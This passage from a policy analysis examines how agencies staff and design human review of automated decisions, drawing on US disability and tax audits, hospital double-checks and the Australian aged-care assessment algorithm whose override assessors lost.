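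A flag of this quality would bring the benefits agency's total to about £370,000, compared with £270,000 in the table. The agency could reduce this by re-deciding more files. On GAO's figures, the chance of error falls to the 4.4% threshold after about 40% of files, which hold 72% of the faults. Re-deciding those, plus 200 random others, would cost about £338,000. With a weaker flag, the agency should therefore re-decide more files, until the flag is so weak that it should re-decide either everything or nothing.

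GAO's estimate probably overstates the benefit of targeting. GAO used the same 30,275 files to rank the types of case and to count their errors, so some types may have looked risky by chance. The Social Security Administration nonetheless adopted targeted selection in February 1991, as GAO later recorded. Under the rules in its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), the agency must now review at least half of these awards, and a predictive model selects them from those most likely to be wrong. A separate quality sample measures accuracy.

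The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* shows how much the harm per error matters. In fiscal year 2024, reviewers changed only 1.6% of the awards they examined, far below the benefits agency's threshold. Yet the programme saved about $12 for every dollar it cost. A review cost about $200, including later appeals, and each lasting reversal saved about $290,000 in lifetime benefits. One lasting reversal in 1,400 reviews would have covered the cost.

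### Finding errors and measuring them

An agency that examines only the riskiest files learns little about the rest. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has therefore run two kinds of audit, one aimed at suspicious tax returns and one random. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They ran several selection methods on results from the IRS's random audits of 2006 to 2014. Each method chose 600 returns a year and then estimated the average underpayment among all taxpayers.

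| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Mostly the highest, with some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| At random within risk bands, with more from the riskier bands | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

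The first three methods found similar amounts of tax, with overlapping confidence intervals, so a little randomness cost little revenue. Making a tenth of the choices random cut the bias by a factor of more than 2.5.

The method using risk bands gave every return a known chance of selection and then weighted each result by the inverse of that chance. The benefits agency can do the same. It re-decides 200 of the 8,000 unflagged files, or one in 40, so each error it finds there counts as 40. The estimate is right on average, but one extra error raises the monthly figure by 40. The IRS estimates from the risk bands were also unstable, varying more than three times as much between runs as those from the first method, so an agency should average several months before it acts on them.

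Random tax audits also burden honest people, who have to produce records to show that they did nothing wrong. A re-decision that an official can make from the existing file is much less intrusive.

### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule assumes that re-deciding a case never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If officials wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, re-deciding everything adds 95 errors a month and its total cost rises to £545,000, which is worse than having no review. The targeted plan's cost rises only to about £288,000, because officials re-decide fewer correct decisions. The threshold for re-deciding a single case becomes about 5.5%, which is higher than the average file's chance of error.

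One per cent may be optimistic, because the SSA expects only about 3,200 of the roughly 5,700 decisions that its reviewers reversed in 2024 to remain reversed after appeals. Similarly, GAO found in 1987 that 40% of claimants whose first-time awards reviewers had reversed won their benefits on appeal. Some of these claimants may have brought new evidence, so a successful appeal does not always mean that the reviewer was wrong. Still, an agency that counts every reversal as a corrected error will exaggerate what its fallback achieves.

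Waiting for a re-decision also harms claimants. If the average harm is £10, the agency should add that to the £40, and the threshold rises to about 5.6%. The harm could be many times greater for someone with no other income.

Errors don't all do the same harm either. Suppose a wrong refusal does £1,800 of harm and a wrong grant £200, which keeps the average at £1,000. The threshold is then about 2.5% for refusals and 22% for grants. The agency's system recommends 2,000 refusals, 250 of them wrong, so the average refusal has a 12.5% chance of error and is worth deciding again. Only about 3% of grants are wrong. Re-deciding every refusal and no grants would reduce the total to £175,000 and wouldn't require a risk model. The agency would still need to sample the grants.

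A government that counts only its own money will target awards rather than denials. In 1988, state agencies made about 42,000 wrong disability decisions, over 31,000 of them denials. The SSA's reviews corrected nearly half of the wrong first-time awards but fewer than 2% of the wrong denials, because the law required it to check decisions in the claimant's favour. That imbalance remains in the 2026 rules, which leave reviews of denials to the SSA's discretion. The $12 return may be accurate, but it leaves out people who should have received a benefit and didn't.

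Finally, the cheapest plan may be unlawful. The targeted plan leaves 7,800 decisions a month that no human has really made. If the GDPR applies and the agency has no legal basis for automating them, it must re-decide everything for £450,000 a month, which is £180,000 more than the targeted plan costs. The extra cost is a reason to ask the legislature for a better rule, but it doesn't justify ignoring the current one.

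### A fallback that nobody has staffed

Re-deciding all 10,000 files at an hour each would take 10,000 hours. An official has about 150 working hours a month after leave and training, so the agency would need about 67 full-time staff to finish in a month. It has two reviewers, who would again have under two minutes for each file if they had to re-decide everything in that time. Even the targeted plan needs about 15 people.

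The SSA sent back fewer decisions when its second check lacked qualified staff. Its doctors examined nearly all cases in its random quality sample, but only about a third of those in the much larger group that the 1980 law required it to review. Both groups were random samples of the same decisions, yet reviewers sent back 3.1% of first-time awards in the first group and 2.2% in the second. Staff told GAO that the shortage of doctors explained the difference.

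Double checks of medicines in hospitals are a clearer case of a fallback becoming nominal. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses did over 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A study of children's units, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, describes the process as "performative at best". The wards were short of staff and time, and some nurses saw no point in rechecking a dose that hadn't changed for three shifts. One nurse said managers had refused to drop the rule for oral medicines. Hospitals would probably protect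 patients better by requiring fewer checks and giving the second nurse enough time to start each one from the original order.

Staffing also has to keep up with demand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that hiring adds review capacity linearly at best, while the work can grow at a compound rate. Its examples are patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone with an AI model can submit more. A benefits office is less exposed because only a limited number of people can claim, but each could send more appeals and longer letters. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), if every action gets the same depth of review while the volume grows, reviewers skim, queues stall or managers weaken the check.

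Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and tracking the age of the queue. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause its less important work or add reviewers. If the benefits agency can pay for only five people to re-decide cases, they can handle 750 a month, and accepting all 2,200 files would add 1,450 to the backlog every month. The agency should raise the threshold until about 750 files a month pass it, and stop using recommendations for any class of decision that this leaves without adequate protection.

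The staff also need to remember how to decide without the system. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn from the system's failures and forget when they don't practise. The smallest share of cases that they must work themselves to keep their skill is

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where γ is the rate of forgetting, φ the rate of learning and π the share of cases in which the system fails. If φ is ten times γ, people must work 67% of cases when the system fails in 5% of them, and 91% when it fails in 1%. A better system makes the fallback more expensive to maintain.

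Those high shares depend on the assumption that people learn only from failures. In an extension of the model, people also learn from checking correct outputs. If they learn half as much from such a check as from a failure, the 91% falls to about 17%. The direction of the effect is plausible, but these percentages are not a reliable basis for staffing plans without measurements of how fast officials lose their skills.

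### Reviewers who rely on the fallback

A reviewer who knows that someone else will catch mistakes may try less hard. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, define this "social loafing" as putting less effort into a task in a team than when alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises earlier research showing that people are more likely to loaf when their partner performs well, and may work harder to make up for a poor one. A very good fallback could therefore weaken the first review. Loafing is less likely when others can see what each person contributed, so the agency should tell reviewers which of their errors the re-decision found.

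The chance of a check also matters. Economists study this with inspection games, in which one side chooses whether to cut corners and the other chooses whether to check. Suppose a reviewer saves £5 worth of effort by approving a file unread, and loses £100 if caught. The reviewer has reason to read the file only if the chance of a check is above 5%. Suppose also that a check costs the manager £40, and that catching a nominal approval is worth £400. The manager has reason to check only if more than 10% of approvals are nominal. If each responds to the other, managers end up checking 5% of files, and 10% of approvals are nominal.

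Doubling the penalty to £200 doesn't reduce nominal approvals. Managers can now deter reviewers by checking 2.5% of files, so they check less, and 10% of approvals are still nominal. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a model of an AI that solves tasks and an auditor that checks it. The paradox disappears if managers can't reduce the checks when things seem to be going well. A fixed monthly sample prevents such reductions, and so can a separate inspector with separate rewards, although the inspector may then collude with the people being inspected.

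Rewarding reviewers for accurate decisions works badly when the system is already accurate. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the system is wrong with probability p, careful work changes the result only in that share of cases, so a payment for each correct decision has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p to keep a reviewer working. More complicated payments based on accuracy also grow without limit as p approaches zero.

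Their solution is to plant errors, as in seeded cases, and pay a bonus b for each one the reviewer corrects. If a share ρ of cases is seeded, a reviewer who cares only about expected pay chooses the effort e at which

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q(e) is the chance of catching an error, c(e) is the cost of the effort, and the dashes mean the effect of a little more effort. The system's error rate doesn't appear in the equation. In their simplest example, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If this is scaled so that full effort costs the reviewer £5 a file, an agency that wants a 70% catch rate would have to pay £140 for each correct decision when the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and £1,400 when it is wrong in 0.5%. With 3% of files seeded, a bonus of about £233 for each planted error caught would achieve the same catch rate in both cases, at an average of £4.90 a file.

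This result is proved for rational reviewers rather than observed in a benefits office. Like any seeded test, the scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors, and the agency would have to deduct something from the bonus for needless overrides. Salaried officials may respond more to workload, pride in their work or their manager's opinion than to £233.

Checks can also lead adjudicators to take more care over the types of case they expect to be sampled and less over others, as Ho and colleagues warn in the ACUS draft. Choosing files after the decision, with some chance of selection for every type, makes it harder to adjust care in this way. The sample may also have to be large. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models scientific peer review and includes a threshold above which careful assessments change how authors behave, even if every ordinary reviewer takes shortcuts.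 It assumes that the institution provides extra people for those assessments rather than taking them from the same overworked reviewers.

### Managers who would rather not know

A failed test can force a manager to suspend a system and explain a backlog of 8,000 claims, so the manager may prefer an easier test, a narrower definition of error or no test at all.

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time lawyers checked a random 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for legal errors so that the judges could correct them. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection to compare the reviewed decisions fairly with the rest. In records of nearly 600,000 cases, it found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts reversed the decisions.

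They concluded from internal records that this was "likely by design". The board had to report an accuracy rate, and every recorded error would lower it. The board claimed 91% to 95% accuracy while counting errors very leniently, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). When the review team found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the case still came back to the board nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this isn't the error rate for all decisions, but it is hard to reconcile with careful checking. David Ames, who had led the review team, writes with Handan-Nader and colleagues in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the programme gave Congress "the appearance of accuracy". GAO made a milder version of this criticism about the SSA in 1994, noting that the agency's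 accuracy rates reflected its own decisions about how to measure errors.

To make this kind of evasion harder, the benefits agency should define an error before testing starts, and have people outside the manager's chain of command choose the files and judge the answers. It could pair an outside auditor with an experienced official from another office to combine independence with knowledge of the work. Ho and colleagues also want reviewers to have protected time, because otherwise quality review becomes an "unfunded mandate" that loses out to production targets. Re-decisions need a separate budget too, because a manager who has to pay £40 for each one saves money by finding nothing wrong. The agency should also treat a missed test as a failed one.

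ACUS's official recommendation, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, suggests combining peer review, random sampling and targeted review, and checking periodically whether they work. There is less evidence for these remedies than for the problem, since no study of the veterans' board's quality has shown a reformed programme succeeding on the same scale. Because the board selected cases for review at random, researchers were able to discover that its reviews were failing. An agency that can't staff every re-decision it would like to make can choose at random among files of similar risk, then compare later appeals and corrections between the files it re-decided and those it didn't.

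## What happened when Australian aged-care assessors could not override the algorithm?

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the level of government funding that older Australians receive for help at home. The algorithm is part of a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Assessors can no longer change the level if they think it is wrong, whereas most of the reviewers described so far could change a recommendation, at least formally.

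The money comes from Support at Home, a programme that aims to help older people keep living in their own homes. According to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), the health department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for aged-care assessments, and about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

### From an interview to a funding level

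An assessor visits or calls the older person and enters answers about their health, mobility and circumstances. Where relevant, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests. The algorithm then works in three steps: it identifies what the person can do, accounts for how well their needs are already met, and adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex. Suppose two women both need help with showering, but one has a daughter who comes every morning to help. The second step could produce different results for them, and the third could raise the level of either woman if she also had dementia.

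The result is a numbered Support at Home level, a place in a more basic programme, or no ongoing home support. A separate algorithm sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits.

In an email that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, an official discussed how much of this was public. The Aged Care Rules set out the first two steps but not the regression equations (formulas that weigh several factors together) behind the third, so an older person couldn't work out their own level from the rules. The official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box" and that outside experts could examine it. That may be true, but outside experts can check even a simple formula only if they have it.

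Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists the IAT is a rules-based algorithm, not artificial intelligence, but this makes little difference to an assessor who has to accept the result.

### How the override disappeared

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the tool went live. The released documents show that officials settled the change in the last weeks of October 2025. They prepared talking points for phone calls to assessment organisations on the eve of the launch, when the new edition of the assessment manual came out.

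Under that manual, assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care. They could not use an override to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The software would ask for a reason for every override. The department planned to monitor overrides from the first day. It would raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers as part of managing those employers' contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

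Officials expected assessors to ask a question that began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments, and that assessors would still use their judgement when filling in the questionnaire.

The department justified the change by citing section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, which prescribes the criteria for each level and, in its view, leaves no room to approve a different one. Senator Paul Scarr objected in *Senate Speech* (March 2026) that the section doesn't mention overrides. The objection is weak because a rule that assigns a level to everyone who meets certain criteria removes the choice without mentioning it. The department withheld its legal advice, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that the law gives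 assessors no authority to replace the result. The rule against fettering a discretion is therefore little help to an older person here, since it applies only where the official has a choice. The department's legal argument doesn't explain why the government wrote the rule that way.

The evidence from before the launch doesn't support removing the override either. In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial that collected 22,002 assessments, and it hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding decisions, and it thought it prudent to do this for a period before letting the system affect anyone's funding. It did not review the modelling, and its remit excluded whether the algorithm could replace a human decision-maker. It called the possibility that a person would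 still make the final decision an important limitation of its opinion.

### Complaints from families and providers

Criticism reached Parliament within months. Egan (2026) reported in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister, Sam Rae, on 9 February whether the reforms were "robo aged care", an allusion to Robodebt. Healthed points out that Robodebt sent out notices without human involvement in individual cases, while an IAT assessor interviews the older person. The assessor therefore has evidence that Robodebt staff often lacked, but no power to act on it.

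Some of the worst cases concerned urgency. The tool repeatedly failed to account for how fast people with motor neurone disease were deteriorating, and on 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) mentions a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had set. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of wrong results. Providers gain when their clients get more funding, so their examples are not a neutral sample, but they show that the concern isn't limited to one disease.

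The department attributed wrong results to the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The department may be partly right, since a wrong answer in the questionnaire can produce a wrong level. But an assessor who gets an absurd result from accurate answers has no honest way to correct it. They can leave the result alone or exaggerate an answer, much as some Polish job counsellors chose answers to get the profile they wanted. If assessors exaggerate answers, the department's monitoring of overrides won't detect it, and the data for improving the algorithm will get worse.

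### What the review figures can show

An older person or their registered supporter has 28 days after receiving a classification to ask the department in writing to review it. Liao reports 989 requests for review of IAT decisions since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
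|---|---|---|
| Department affirmed the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 22% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 35% |
| Applicant had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not in any listed category | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 132 (59%). That is high, but it isn't the algorithm's error rate, because most people who ask for a review think they got too little, as with other appeals. Some of the changed decisions may also reflect new medical evidence or a corrected answer.

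The 92 affirmed decisions are also hard to interpret. If the reviewing official has to apply the same criteria as the algorithm, affirming a decision shows that the department followed its rules, not that the person got suitable care. The 215 withdrawals could include people who got what they needed another way, as well as people who gave up or died.

The department has cited more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If that pace continued, fewer than one person in 100 asked for a review in the first seven months. Neither the 132 changed decisions nor the 59% gives a sensible estimate of how many assessments were wrong. Counting only the 132 as errors would put the share at about 0.1%, while applying the 59% to everybody would mean that most assessments were wrong. The sixfold rise in requests doesn't resolve this, because the new programme, its new fees and news coverage of the tool could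 also have increased requests.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted at the time that the investigation covered complaints about the system, not the algorithm itself. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

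The Ombudsman's report, released on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

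In the report, the Ombudsman also assessed the department against two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, which were meant to apply to automated government decisions generally. The first was that people should have a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and that the public should be able to see the business rules and algorithms. The second was that a body should monitor and audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman found that the department had complied with neither. On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but couldn't yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

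The investigation's findings concern what happens to a person when the algorithm gets their case wrong, so they would hold even if the algorithm were very accurate. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, and its findings don't show that assessors would do better on average.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates, the officials who formally make the decisions, replace the algorithm's result when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

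Other inquiries have covered the tool as part of a broader subject. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) has terms of reference that include access to services, co-payments and the effect on hospitals, with a report due on 24 November 2026. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits and rising prices among the features that can undermine the programme's purpose. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported in June that a government "rapid review" of how the system sets priorities left out human oversight.

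### The government's case

The government's best argument is consistency. Two people with the same needs could get different amounts because they had different assessors. Funding is also limited, so a generous assessor who raises one person's level leaves less for somebody else. Green's evidence on judges and police gives the government's argument some support, since people with discretion over an algorithm often used that discretion badly.

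The algorithm guarantees the same result only for the same answers. If one assessor records that a man can dress himself and another records that he needs help, he could get two different funding levels. The department hasn't shown that removing the override made funding more consistent between assessors. It could test this by having two assessors interview the same people separately.

The department also points to the 2023 trial and to the assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. Liao reports evidence to a Senate committee that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both accounts can be right, because the trial tested the questions and collected the data used to build the algorithm. Such data can't show how well the finished algorithm works on new people. The Ombudsman added that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier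 legislation.

### Three ways to correct a result

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) says the government tried to pre-empt its defeat that morning by offering human override only in "outlier" cases. The House of Representatives, where the government has a majority, must also pass the bill before it can become law.

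Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) describes three changes in the bill. Qualified assessors could overturn a result that understates a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the department used the tool. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a backdated reassessment.

The government's alternative is a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It is not yet clear how much power the reviewers will have. Liao describes an escalation pathway in which assessors can change what goes into the system but the algorithm still sets the funding. If the January route works the same way, reviewers will be able to correct wrong answers entered into the system but not flaws in the formula.

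| | Ordinary review | Exceptional-circumstances route | Override under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must start it | The older person or a registered supporter, within 28 days | Not settled, though advocates want to be able to | The assessor, or the older person for a past decision |
| Who can benefit | Anyone who objects in time | People with complex or unusual cases | Anyone whose assessor sees that the result is too low |
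| Speed | Months for many people | Unknown, and not before January 2027 | Immediate for new assessments |
| Main cost | A second official's time | A second official's time, for fewer cases | Higher funding for some people, and reassessments |

The ordinary review is the weakest of these for the people most at risk. Someone with dementia and no family may not understand the notice, let alone answer it within 28 days. The review is also slow. The department finalised about 87 requests a month on average, so the 383 still open in early June would take more than four months to clear at that rate, even if no new ones arrived.

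The exceptional route could help people whose needs are obviously unusual. It would be less useful to someone with common conditions who is assigned a level one step too low, because nothing about the case looks exceptional. Outliers also have to be identified. If the algorithm does this, it will tend to miss the cases it has misclassified. If assessors do it, they will make much the same judgement as they would under an override, but cases will also have to wait in a queue.

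An override by the assessor helps people sooner than other fallbacks and doesn't depend on a frail person complaining. It adds only a few minutes for writing a reason, because the assessor has already done the interview. The A$1.5 billion already pays for trained people to meet applicants, so ignoring their judgement saves almost nothing on staff.

The bill still has two weaknesses. It lets assessors correct only results that are too low, so every override adds to spending or lengthens somebody else's wait. Reassessments of past cases would also compete with new cases, and 10,000 requests would add about 9% to the October 2025 queue. The department could limit both problems by having a second assessor re-decide a random sample of overrides and by reassessing people with urgent needs first.

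Even if assessors regain the power to override the algorithm, they may not use it. Like Poland's job counsellors, they would have to justify each change, and the department monitors overrides. Unless the department also checks the results that assessors accept, they may decide that agreeing with the algorithm is safer.

### What the 2027 review could settle

The government has announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The review could show what share of people get a wrong result, which the Ombudsman's investigation did not. To do that, the reviewers would need pairs of experienced clinicians to independently decide a random sample of assessments again.

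The review could also have a second assessor repeat the interview, to test the department's claim that assessors cause the errors. If the new answers differ and lead to a better level, the first interview was at fault. If the answers match and the clinicians still think the level is wrong, the fault lies in the formula or the choice of questions.

The 11 validated tests need the same scrutiny. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* warns that their error rates compound when assessors use them together. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. This figure overstates the problem because few people need every test and one wrong score may not change a person's level. Rerunning real assessments with slightly different scores would show how often small errors change the level.

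Parliament has to decide how much Australia should spend on home care, and whether it is worse to give one person too little than to make another wait, because no such test can answer those questions. But the department could already be collecting evidence on the override by asking assessors to record the level they would choose before they see the software's. These records would show how often assessors disagree with the algorithm, in which direction, and for which kinds of people, without changing anyone's funding.
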